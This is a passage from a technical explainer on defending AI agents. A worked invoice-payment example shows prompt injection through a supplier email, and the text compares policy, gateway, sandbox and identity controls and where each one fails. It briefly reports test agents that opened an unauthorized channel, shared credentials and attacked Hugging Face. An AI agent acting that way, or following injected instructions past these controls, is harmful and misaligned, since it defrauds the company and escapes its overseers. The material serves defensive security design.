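| The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages | Expansion | The policy takes effect only after approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Send Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing | The policy takes effect automatically |
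| One email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | Also send email, if the instruction has fooled the model | Expansion | The approver can refuse |

Without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property *Progent* calls *monotonic confinement*. For the invoice agent, the updating model would read the supplier register and narrow the transfer rule to A-100. If the email then persuaded the model to replace A-100 with A-999, the new policy would allow a call that the old one blocked. *Progent*'s overview describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of permitted calls, but this replacement produces a different set that is no larger. The guarantee therefore requires the solver to treat any change as an expansion unless the new set is a subset of the old one.

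The guarantee also depends on the first policy. If the model begins by allowing transfers to any account, a payment to A-999 needs no expansion, so nobody is asked to approve it. The guarantee depends just as much on who approves expansions. A company can have Progent refuse all expansions, approve them all or send them to a person. Refusing them all would have stopped the example at the to-do list, and approving them all would let the injection through.

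Shi and colleagues tested their own system, Progent, on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that agents remained about as able to complete tasks on both benchmarks. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo required approval. The rule check takes little compute, but the updating model must also process each tool result, which adds model calls. The AgentDojo result also comes from an agent that was easy to attack. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, two recent models resisted nearly all such attacks unaided, so Progent would have much less to prevent with them.

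*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results may induce the model that updates the policies to relax them. The second objection concerns a design that protects updates with two separate prompts. The solver largely resolves it, provided that a careful person handles the expansions. The first objection remains because a solver can compare two policies but cannot determine whether either suits the task.

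### AgentGuard

Progent's rules cover only tools and their arguments, so they can express the amount and the account in the payment rule but not the clerk's status. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) bases the decision on a wider set of attributes and moves it to a separate control server. A developer adds a client to the agent with about ten lines of code. The client intercepts each tool call, sends it to the server with its context, and enforces the server's decision. The client is the policy enforcement point, and the server is the policy decision point.

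A policy in AgentGuard can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments, the target address and the history of the session. The server can apply fixed rules, use a language model to assess the call, or hold the call for a person to review. The last option fits the 2,600-euro invoice that Maria has to confirm. One server can handle agents on many machines, so the finance department could enter the 2,000-euro ceiling once for all of them.

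The design is weak at the client, because the server bases its decision on the identity, role and trust level that the agent's side supplies. An attacker who controlled the agent's process could claim a different role or bypass the client and call the tool directly. To prevent this, the server would need to verify the role against an independent record, and the tool would need to reject calls that do not come through the client.

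Luo and colleagues report no measurements of attacks stopped, tasks completed or delay added, so the case for AgentGuard currently rests on its design. Their comparison with ten other systems, including Progent and CaMeL, covers only features and is their own assessment. They leave multi-agent systems to future work, so the first condition of the payment rule, which traces authority from Maria through two agents, goes beyond the protection they describe.

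### When a tool changes

All these rules identify a tool by its name, which is a weak identifier. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may share a name. The fields MCP lists for a tool definition are a name, a description, input and output schemas, and some optional display and behaviour fields, with no version number or provider's signature.

Suppose the transfer tool at first takes only an invoice number and looks up the account in the supplier register, so the company's rule doesn't need to cover accounts. Later the provider adds an optional "account" argument that overrides the register. The tool keeps its name and its calls still satisfy the rule, but an injected account number can now redirect the payment.

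MCP provides for changes of this kind, mainly to keep clients up to date. A server should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, and each list includes a hint about how long a client may reuse it (five minutes in the specification's example). Neither measure prompts anyone to review the rule.

ETDI, a proposal for tool definitions covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey, adds the missing identity. The provider signs each definition, gives it a version and declares the permissions the tool requires. A host can then verify that the transfer tool's provider and version are the ones the company approved. When the version changes, the earlier approval no longer applies, and a reviewer can compare the new arguments and permissions with the rule before the agent receives the tool. The reviewer should also read the new description, because it enters the model's context and could contain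 an instruction.

The provider of a remote tool can change the code on its server without changing the tool's signed definition, so the signature does not guarantee how the tool will behave. Zhou and Zhang point out that the services behind the tool must still enforce the limits on its permissions.

### Keeping the bank key from the model

A permitted call still needs a credential. If the bank key were in the model's context, an attacker could inject an instruction to include the key in an email, and the recipient could then make payments without using the tool. A *credential broker* holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf.

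In DADL, Dunkel's format for describing web services as tools, a tool definition refers to a key by a logical name such as "vault/bank-key". When the model calls the tool, a shared runtime looks up the key and adds it to the outgoing request, so the model never receives it. Developers can also share and review the definition without exposing the key. However, the runtime has access to the credentials for every tool, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

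Hiding a key from the agent does not restrict what the agent can do with it. A model that has followed the supplier's email can ask the broker for a transfer to A-999 without seeing the bank key. The brokers that Zhou and Zhang describe therefore add conditions. MiniScope handles requests within a session and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. SUDP goes further by tying the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. Maria would approve a transfer of 1,200 euros to A-100 for invoice 4711, and the custodian of the key would carry out only an operation that matched. This protects her if the model changes the account after she has approved the payment, but not if she approves a transfer to A-999 herself.

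Local MCP servers read credentials from their environment and, by default, don't isolate them from the agent. If the agent can run commands on the same machine with the same rights, it may be able to read the credentials there.

### Hidden effects and harmful sequences

A gateway can check the call to a tool but may not be able to check what the tool then does. Suppose the transfer tool also emails a payment notice to the address on the invoice and includes a list of the supplier's other open invoices. The payment rule allows the call because the amount and account are correct, and the tool sends the list to whoever put that address on the invoice.

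A composite tool in DADL is a short program that makes several calls behind one tool name. Tool authors can label each tool "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous", but DADL does not specify what should happen when a composite labelled "read" calls a tool labelled "dangerous". Dunkel recommends that a cautious runtime apply the strictest label it encounters while running the composite. The runtime also logs each inner call under the composite's name, so someone can at least find the effect later.

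MCP's annotations have a similar limit. A server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and a client may use that label to decide whether to ask for confirmation. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files. It recommends network controls or sandboxing where a company needs a guarantee.

Calls that are harmless alone can also do harm in combination. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to send email, but reading the records and then emailing them to an outsider is a breach. The same post on annotations describes the general case with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The invoice agent and its sub-agent have all three, because the mailbox contains private data and untrusted content, and the reference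 text on a bank transfer can carry data out of the company.

A ceiling on each payment does not limit the total an agent can pay. If the rule did not require each payment to match an order, the agent could pay 6,000 euros in three transfers of 2,000, each within its ceiling. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

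Several systems that Zhou and Zhang survey check the history as well as the current call. SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agent's interactions, and VIGIL checks the order of events and how values move between calls. Bounded Agents keeps a session history and a budget. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on one action at a time. Otherwise, for example, if 2,000 euros remain and two requests for 1,500 arrive together, both can pass before either reduces the balance.

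A gateway also has to group calls by task. MCP removed protocol-level sessions in July 2026, along with the header that identified them, so a company that wants a budget for each task must attach its own task identifier to every call. The host program has to set the identifier, because a model that could change it could start a new budget.

Some attacks succeed without a forbidden tool call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output. For example, the invoice agent could tell Maria that the supplier has confirmed its new account, and she could make the transfer herself within her own limit of 5,000 euros.

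## Controls on the runtime, and what the three layers cover together

A program has to open invoice 4711 before the invoice agent can read it. If the file contains hidden code and the program runs it, the code has all of the program's rights. It might read the supplier list, look for the bank key or connect to an outside address. The gateway checks only the agent's call to read the invoice, which is permitted.

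A control on the runtime restricts the process itself. The usual method is a *sandbox*, an environment where a process can reach only the files, programs and network addresses the operator has assigned to it. The invoice reader needs one folder and no network access. With only those rights, hidden code could still falsify the reader's output, but it could not find the bank key or send anything out.

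### A container for each tool server

Local MCP servers usually run as child processes of the agent and inherit its rights on the machine. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) instead runs each server in a container, an isolated group of processes with its own view of the file system and network. The server's code stays the same, but its developer first writes a manifest that lists the kinds of access the server needs, in a vocabulary adapted from Android's app permissions. When the agent starts the server, the user fills in the details, such as which folder or which host. The container receives only the access specified this way, and its firewall drops all other outgoing connections. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound aborts the run.

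The invoice reader's manifest would list only file access, and an administrator would specify the folder of incoming invoices. The transfer tool would get access to the bank's host and the one environment variable that contains the bank key.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to draft manifests for 296 popular MCP servers from the servers' source code. According to these drafts, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables (where keys are often kept) and 74.1% read files. Most servers therefore have a legitimate need for the kinds of access a data thief would want, so the protection comes mainly from restricting each server to specific folders and hosts.

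The reported accuracy of the drafts, 80.9%, is based on a small sample. The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to review the drafts, but 74% did not reply. Developers accepted 17 drafts and rejected four. A more informative test compared the drafts with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers, and 96.5% of the individual entries matched. Most errors were permissions that the models had left out, which would make a server fail but would not expose the company.

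The team then ran malicious servers in the containers. One, which they wrote themselves, steals the key a user needs to log in to other machines. Without a container, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access also restricted, it could not read the key. In tests on two public collections, AgentBound stopped attacks that needed a forbidden file, program or host. It did not stop a server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers still went through a permitted endpoint. A payment to A-999 would also get through, because the bank's host is on the list and the firewall does not compare account numbers.

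The containers added a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each operation after that. Their isolation depends on the container software and the operating system's kernel, so a flaw in either could let a malicious server escape.

### Filters on outgoing traffic

An operator can also filter traffic outside the agent's process. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues for this because an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks. In the paper's design, an agent cannot send anything by default. For each task, a policy authority permits it to send a certain type of data to a certain destination for a stated purpose. A *sidecar*, a separate program that runs beside the agent, intercepts every message and allows it, removes parts of it, refuses it or asks the user.

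Checking where an agent sends data is easier than checking what it sends. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a rule on destinations can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sending too much data to an approved one. If Maria has allowed the agent to send one poor scan to a hosted text-recognition service, for example, the agent could also send the whole supplier list over the same connection.

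To prevent this, the sidecar must determine what the message contains and whether that suits the purpose. The proposal uses rules about which information may pass between which roles. For example, medical details may go to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service. The sidecar would check each transfer against data labels, much as Fides does inside the agent. It would also need the message unencrypted. Tran and colleagues present this as a reference design for further research and leave open how finely to divide the permissions.

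### Requests from a browser

If the bank has no API, the payment sub-agent has to use the bank's website through a browser, and its tools are clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks and keystrokes would be close to useless, because a click at the same point on the screen might open a statement or send money, depending on the page.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the HTTP requests that the clicks produce. An agent can reach the order button on Amazon in many ways, but placing the order always sends the same kind of request. The website's developers would publish an *agent sitemap*, which gives each relevant request a name such as "PlaceOrder" and specifies where to find values such as the total. Developers or administrators then write policies for the named actions. One policy might let the agent view the shopping cart, and another might let it place an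 order up to a maximum amount.

At the start of a task, a language model selects the narrowest set of policies that covers the user's request and fills in any limits. It reads only the request and the policies, so text on a web page cannot influence the selection. The user confirms the result, and a browser extension enforces it for the whole session.

To enforce a spending limit on Amazon, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page and make sure it is up to date, because the order request doesn't include the total. An agent could still split a purchase into several orders below the limit, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

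Meng and colleagues report that their policies blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, and added 7.25% to 15% to response time. The models selected policies with over 94% accuracy, which leaves some errors for the user to catch in the confirmation dialog. The sitemaps may be a bigger obstacle, because somebody has to write one for every website and update it whenever the site changes. If an entry is missing or wrong, the user is no better protected than before.

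ceLLMate does not track where the agent found a value. If the payment sub-agent entered A-999 in the bank's transfer form, the extension would block the payment only if someone had written a condition on the account number.

### Events in the operating system

On Linux, a process has to go through the kernel to open a file, start a program or make a network connection. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks these events with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. A rule can notify the agent, block an operation or kill the process. It can also depend on earlier events, because the engine labels processes and files according to what has influenced them. For instance, the company could block any process that has read the supplier list from connecting to an outside address, including processes started by a script inside a tool.

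Few of the instructions people give agents are specific enough for the kernel to enforce. "Never modify upstream source code", for example, doesn't specify which folders contain that code. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,127 policies that software could in principle check by observing files and system events. Only 26.4% contained all the necessary details. The rest depended on the project or the current task.

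ActPlane lets the agent translate instructions into rules because the agent has already read the project. A compromised agent might write useless rules, so the rules loaded before the agent starts stay in force, and the agent can only add restrictions.

The researchers tested 38 rules on five recorded runs each. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 runs, compared with 48.9% for Fides and 45.3% for pattern matching on tool calls. An outcome counted as right if the agent went back to following the rules after a violation or finished a compliant run without interference. The test favoured a kernel control, because the harm in two of the three types of violation occurred in a script or behind a harmless-looking command. The systems performed about equally on direct violations. ActPlane intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant runs.

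Much of its success came from telling the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply. Without these explanations, the same engine detected nearly as many violations but reached the right outcome in only 53.7% of runs.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks that required something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Without ActPlane, 106 ended in harm. ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. In the 28 cases it missed, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file or inside another service. The 74% probably overstates the protection against prompt injection, because a model wrote each task's rules from a description that asked for the harmful act. Maria's request to pay the invoices due this week, by contrast, doesn't mention the email in the mailbox.

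ActPlane slowed a replay of agent activity by 1.9%, and a much heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

### Six places for a check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a system can check an agent's action. The table uses their comparison to show what each check could block.

| Placement | Information available | What it can block | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
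| Guard next to the model | Tool name and arguments | A proposed call | Tools called by another route |
| Guard in the program that runs the agent | Task, plan, calls to sub-agents | A step that does not fit the task | Anything outside that framework |
| Wrapper around a tool | Tool and arguments | A call with forbidden arguments | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| Gateway or tool server | Object, operation, contents of the token | A call outside the policy or the token's scope | May lack the task and the origin of the data |
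| Sandbox or operating system | Files, processes, connections | Access to a forbidden file, program or host | Misuse of permitted access |
| The service itself | Operation, resource, credential | An operation the credential does not cover | Often identifies only the credential's holder |

Surapani and colleagues find that placing a check closer to the resource, and farther from the model, makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task. A sandbox can stop a command that deletes every file on the machine, but it cannot determine whether Maria's task called for a particular email. Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds. These controls can restrict which services an agent may call, but the agent's credential does not record which user's task justifies the call.

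The three runtime systems all get some of the missing context from elsewhere. AgentBound asks the user for folders and hosts, ceLLMate derives limits from the user's request, and ActPlane has a model write the rules. All three enforce the result strictly, even when a folder is wrong or a rule is badly translated.

### How much each placement covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) examines how many of an agent's actions reach any control. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to remote tools, direct network connections and processes that keep running after a call has ended. It then derives which of these paths a control in each position could check.

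| Position of the control | Paths it could check, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools | 3 |
| Permission checks in the agent's own program | 5 |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 |

The counts leave out paths whose coverage depends on how the company connects its systems. Five of the 15 paths bypass every position except the kernel. The kernel cannot check a tool that works only within the memory of the agent's own program, but the program's permission checks cover that case. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining kernel checks with the program's permission checks. Gateways are the largest group among the existing systems they classify, and only ActPlane enforces rules in the kernel.

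These counts come from an analysis of designs, and a real control may cover less. To measure actual coverage, the researchers ran a fixed set of 15 actions and used a separate kernel sensor to record what happened. ActPlane checked seven. The other eight, including all seven tool calls in the set, took effect unchecked because ActPlane did not monitor the relevant events. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried.

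The result is compatible with the 75.8% that Zheng and colleagues report, because *ActPlane* tests whether agents end up complying with a set of rules, while *guardscope* tests whether any control examines an action. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table remains untested. An action counts as checked even if the control makes the wrong decision about it. For example, a gateway that checks only amounts would let the payment to A-999 through, and the payment would still count as checked.

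An operator should also test a control before relying on it, because a container can start running before its restrictions take effect. Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues try an action the policy forbids, and continue only if the control blocks it and logs the denial.

### Three attacks on the invoice agent

Suppose Maria's company uses controls in all three layers. The agent tracks where its data came from, the gateway applies the four-part payment rule, and every tool runs in a container that allows access only to listed folders and hosts. An attacker might try to have invoice 4711 paid to A-999, steal the supplier list through a script inside a tool, or get A-999 added to the supplier register before the agent starts work.

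| Attack | Reasoning layer | Tool integration layer | Runtime layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model follows the email and proposes a transfer to A-999 | Stops it, because the account number came from an email | Stops it, because A-999 is not the registered account | Allows it, because the process, key and host are the usual ones |
| A script in the invoice file tries to send out the supplier list | Has no record of it | Allows the call, because the agent may read invoices | Stops it, because the folder and destination are not on the list |
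| The supplier register already contains A-999 | Allows it, because the register counts as trusted | Allows it, because all four conditions are true | Allows it, because the process, key and host are the usual ones |

Two layers can stop the transfer in the first attack, so the company is still protected if either the labels are wrong or the gateway's rule omits the account. If both fail, the runtime does not check the recipient. The bank's cap on the credential would limit each payment to 2,000 euros but would not prevent this one.

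Only the runtime layer stops the script. If the invoice reader had access to the supplier list and permission to use a hosted service, the script might send the list to that service, and a filter that checks only destinations would allow it. The script could also return false invoice data to the agent. The other layers help in that case, because the data is labelled untrusted and the gateway takes the amount from the order and the account from the register. The false data might still delay the payment or give it a wrong reference.

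None of the three layers stops the payment in the third attack, where a clerk may have copied A-999 from the email into the register without checking it. The labels and the payment rule both rely on the register, so they fail together, and another check against the same register would not help.

The company has to prevent this attack when someone changes the register. The invoice agent only needs to read supplier accounts, so it should not have permission to edit them. When a clerk enters a new account, the company could require a second clerk to call the supplier on a known number before the change takes effect. Without such a check, the agent will keep paying that supplier's invoices to A-999, up to 2,000 euros at a time, until the supplier asks about the missing payments.

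## Maintaining one authoritative identity for each agent

The first condition of the payment rule requires the caller to be the payment sub-agent, acting for a clerk through the invoice agent. To check this, the gateway has to match the name in an access token to an entry in the company's register of agents. The match can fail because each system an agent passes through may use a different name for it.

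Suppose the developers named the invoice agent "ap_helper" in the framework they built it with. The cloud platform runs it as the workload "finance/worker-7", and the authorization server lists it as the OAuth client "c-8821". The mail system has no entry for it. Maria lent the agent her mailbox login during a trial and nobody replaced it, so the mail logs show only Maria.

These names cause trouble only when somebody needs to deal with the agent as a whole. Suppose the finance department suspects that the agent has followed instructions in a malicious email. The department may disable client c-8821, which stops the agent's payments, but the workload keeps running and reading the mailbox as Maria. Someone who later investigates which emails were opened cannot tell whether the agent or Maria opened them.

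### Borrowed logins and static keys

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* reports that sharing a login with an agent has quickly become common. The post draws on public comments and conversations with companies and gives no counts, so it is better evidence of which mistakes people make than of how often.

With a shared login, the company cannot show who carried out a transaction, which matters most in fields such as finance and health. A static API key also does not prove who is using it. Anyone who finds the key can call the service, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. The post also covers agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account. Such an agent can reach everything the employee can, and it will be hard for the company to include in a central register.

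Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they set up an unauthorized channel, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. They also exploited software vulnerabilities, so better credentials alone might not have stopped them.

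Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that every agent should have its own identity. An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, should act under that identity alone. If it does a task for one person, as the invoice agent does for Maria, each request should also carry that person's identity. Thakker also warns about proxies that attach credentials to an agent's requests, like the credential broker that holds the bank key. If the broker uses one shared credential for every agent, the agents all look the same in the bank's logs.

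NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to publish a practice guide with working examples.

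### One record, several sources

To apply these principles to the invoice agent, the company needs an entry that joins its various names. It might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | agent-0142 | Agent register |
| Owner | Head of accounts | Agent register |
| Owner still employed | Yes | Staff directory |
| Purpose | Match invoices to orders and pay those due | Agent register |
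| Approved version | 3.2, with code hash, model version and standing instructions | Build system |
| Permitted tools | Read mailbox, read orders, call payment sub-agent | Policy administration point |
| Name in the framework | ap_helper | Framework configuration |
| Name as a workload | finance/worker-7 | Cloud platform |
| Name as an OAuth client | c-8821 | Authorization server |
| Name in the mail system | None | Mail system |
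| Running copies | run-7f3a, started at 09:02 | Cloud platform |
| Status | Active | Agent register |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Agent register |

The record is authoritative because each field has one source, and every other system reads the field from that source. For example, the agent register checks the staff directory to find out whether the head of accounts still works for the company. If each system kept its own copy of that fact, the two would eventually disagree, and the gateway would have no basis for choosing between them.

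The empty mail entry is also useful, because it shows that the agent has no mail account of its own and must be reading the mailbox through somebody else's.

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, IBM and Intel, recommends a similar register. It would hold each agent's identifiers, versions, permitted runtime credentials, owner, lifecycle state and risk level. The table adds a purpose, which a reviewer can compare with the agent's actual work, and an expiry date, which sets a deadline for that review.

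The agent's owner has to be a person. Maria uses the agent, but somebody must be responsible for it when she is on leave or changes jobs. Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, wants the owner to approve what the agent can do, which systems it can access and which risks it may take.

The Coalition for Secure AI keeps policies separate from identity, so the list of permitted tools in the agent's identity record is only a copy of the one in the place where the finance department manages its policies.

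A company can build such a register by extending its existing directory of staff and software, which the coalition recommends over creating a separate system for agents. Most of NIST's respondents seem to agree. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said that more of them want to adapt existing standards than replace them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Existing systems will need work, though. The OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that agent systems require fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

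SCIM, a standard interface for creating, changing and removing accounts across systems, could keep an agent's names synchronized. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes using it. When the finance department suspends agent-0142, the register could use SCIM to disable c-8821 and any other account recorded for that agent. It could not disable the agent's access to Maria's mailbox, because the record doesn't link that access to the agent.

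### The agent, its version and its running copies

One question in the concept paper is whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. The Coalition for Secure AI seems to support both. It recommends a unique identity that lasts for the agent's whole life and a separate identity for each running instance, derived from a description of the agent's code, configuration and policy.

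A single identifier cannot both persist across an agent's software updates and distinguish copies running at the same time. If the company derived the invoice agent's only identifier from its code, every update would produce a new agent with no owner or history. If it used only a permanent identifier, two copies running at once would look the same in the logs, and nobody could stop one without stopping the other.

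A two-level identifier distinguishes an agent from its individual runs. In "agent-0142/run-7f3a", the first part never changes, and the second part is new each time the agent starts. The company records the agent's version as an attribute of the run.

| Level | Example | When it changes | What the company uses it for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | agent-0142 | Never | Owner, purpose, policies, full history |
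| Version | 3.2 | When code, model, tools or standing instructions change | Testing and approval |
| Running copy | run-7f3a | At every start | Credentials, logs, stopping one copy |

If the agent's name leaves out the version, the payment rule still applies after an update. The rule can refer to agent-0142, and the gateway can separately check that the run uses an approved version. An investigator can also trace a suspicious payment to the run that made it, and then to the model and instructions that run used.

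The coalition's examples don't always maintain this separation. Its sample workload identifier ends in "roles/invoice-agent", which names a role, so every copy in that role would share it. It also allows a "crew" pattern, in which agents that work together share one service account and present a group label. This fits poorly with its advice elsewhere to eliminate shared accounts. With a shared account, the payment sub-agent could read the mailbox and the invoice agent could reach the bank directly.

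A model's identity can't substitute for an agent's either, because the invoice agent and the payment sub-agent could use the same model but have different tools and limits. Even a run number may be too coarse when one process serves several clerks at once. The company then has to record which task each action belongs to, as it already does if it sets a budget for each task.

### How SPIFFE issues a credential

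A running process still has to prove that a name in the register belongs to it. It could use a stored password, but anyone who could read the password could impersonate the process. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that lets a process obtain a credential without already having a secret. NIST's concept paper lists SPIFFE and its implementation, SPIRE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

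If the payment sub-agent is agent-0143, SPIRE would work as follows.

1. An administrator enters a rule in the SPIRE server. The rule pairs an identifier, such as `spiffe://company.example/agent-0143`, with the properties that a process must have to receive it, for example a particular container image and service account.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is running on. It might use evidence from the cloud provider or from a security chip. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent, although it contains no language model.)
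3. The payment sub-agent's process starts and asks the helper for a credential. It presents no password or key.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares that process's properties with the rule.
5. If they match, the server signs a short-lived certificate that contains the identifier. The helper gives the process the certificate and the private key that goes with it.
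6. The process opens an encrypted connection to the gateway. The gateway verifies the server's signature on the certificate, and the process proves that it holds the private key.
7. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires.

SPIFFE calls this credential an SVID, for SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document. An SVID can also be a signed token, which a program can use where it cannot present a certificate. However, anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires.

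The rule in step 1 gives the same identifier to every process that matches it. To include the run number, the deployment software has to either create a rule for each copy or record which copy received which certificate.

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen credential only if the thief cannot renew it. Thakker points out that agents sometimes have a short-lived credential in the same environment as a refresh token, which can obtain new credentials. In that case the company still has a long-lived secret to protect. He recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it, so a copy is useless elsewhere.

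### What attestation proves

Steps 2 and 4 are forms of attestation because they give the server evidence about the machine and the process. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a stronger form for higher-risk agents. The agent's code runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that isolates the code from other software on the machine. The environment creates a key pair and produces a signed statement that links the key to a measurement of what it has loaded. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential. The gateway verifies both the credential and the attestation before granting access.

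The same approach can cover the model. A signed manifest lists the approved model, its version and its provider, and an attestation service compares the manifest with the model the agent has loaded. If they do not match, the agent loses access to high-impact actions and the company begins to revoke the agent's identity. This addresses an attack in which someone replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials.

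Attestation does not stop the attack in the email in Maria's mailbox. When the invoice agent follows the email and proposes a transfer to A-999, it is running the approved code and model on the approved machine, so attestation succeeds. The injected text is in the model's context, which the measurement does not cover. Measuring the context as well would not help much, because every email changes it and the company has no approved value to compare it with.

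Many agents also call a model that runs on its provider's computers. The company can attest the process that sends the request, but it must rely on the provider's statement or attestation to know which model answers. A change by the provider could alter the agent's behaviour without changing any of the company's measurements.

If the rule in step 4 identifies a process by its container, a script from a malicious invoice running in that container also matches the rule and can obtain the agent's certificate. The restrictions on files and network addresses still apply to the script, but the gateway would accept its calls as the agent's.

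To deal with behaviour, the coalition proposes that an agent's credentials also carry changing information, such as its current task, risk level and intent (for example, "process_invoice"). How far the gateway can trust this information depends on who supplies it. If the host program records that Maria started the task at 09:02, the gateway can give that record some weight. If the intent comes from the model's own output, it will probably still be "process_invoice" after the model has followed instructions in the supplier's email. AgentGuard has the same weakness in the roles it accepts from the agent's side.

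### From discovery to removal

Before a company can keep records of its agents, it has to find them. The Coalition for Secure AI puts this in the first phase of adoption, along with eliminating shared accounts and starting a log that nobody can alter. In Maria's company, someone could compare the list of OAuth clients with the list of workloads and look for API keys in configuration files. This would find c-8821 and finance/worker-7, but it would probably miss an agent that a colleague runs on a laptop under his own account, because its actions look like his. The coalition wants automated discovery later, since employees will keep creating agents after the first count.

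Registration gives the agent its permanent identifier, its owner and its expiry date. The company should check these details more carefully when the risk is higher. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, define levels of assurance for people. The Coalition for Secure AI applies these levels to agents, so a low-risk agent may describe itself, while a riskier one needs verified credentials from a trusted party. The coalition's example of an invoice agent ranks as semi-autonomous, which the coalition treats as high capability, and payments are high-risk work, so the agent would need the strictest controls.

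The existing levels for authenticating people don't transfer directly to agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed comments filed with NIST and found a consensus that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. SpruceID (2026), which sells identity software, suggests developing an equivalent method for agents and mapping it to the existing levels.

When the agent is ready to run, the build system signs the agent's software, and the deployment software requests an identity that refers to the signed version. The process obtains its credential when it starts, as in the SPIFFE steps. The company should never build a credential into the software image, because everyone with a copy of the image would have the credential.

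Later events affect the three levels differently.

| Event | Agent | Version | Running copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent starts | No change | No change | New run number and credential |
| New model, tool or instructions | No change | New version needs approval | Old copies stop and new ones start |
| Fault found in one version | No change | Approval withdrawn | Copies of that version stop |
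| One copy behaves oddly | No change | No change | That copy loses its credential |
| Suspension | Marked as suspended | No change | All copies lose their credentials |
| Removal | Marked as retired | No approved version | None |

A change of model should be reviewed as carefully as a change of code. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses the term *identity drift* for when an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust and its permissions stay the same. Suppose the developers give the invoice agent a better model and a tool for editing supplier records. Its name, owner and credentials are still correct, but the head of accounts approved an agent that could only read those records. Requiring a new approval for each version would alert the owner to the new tool.

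A company also needs a rule for when a changed agent counts as a new one. A reasonable rule is to treat changes to code, model or tools as a new version of the same agent, and a change of purpose as a new agent. If the accounts department later wants the same software to negotiate prices with suppliers, a reviewer can learn very little about the new job from the old approval.

Suspension should be reversible, so that the finance department can stop the agent on a suspicion and restore it an hour later. The coalition lists active, revoked and deprecated as the lifecycle states for its register, so the company would have to add a suspended state. When it suspends an agent, the company also has to send the new status to every enforcement point. Until they all receive it, the agent may still be able to act.

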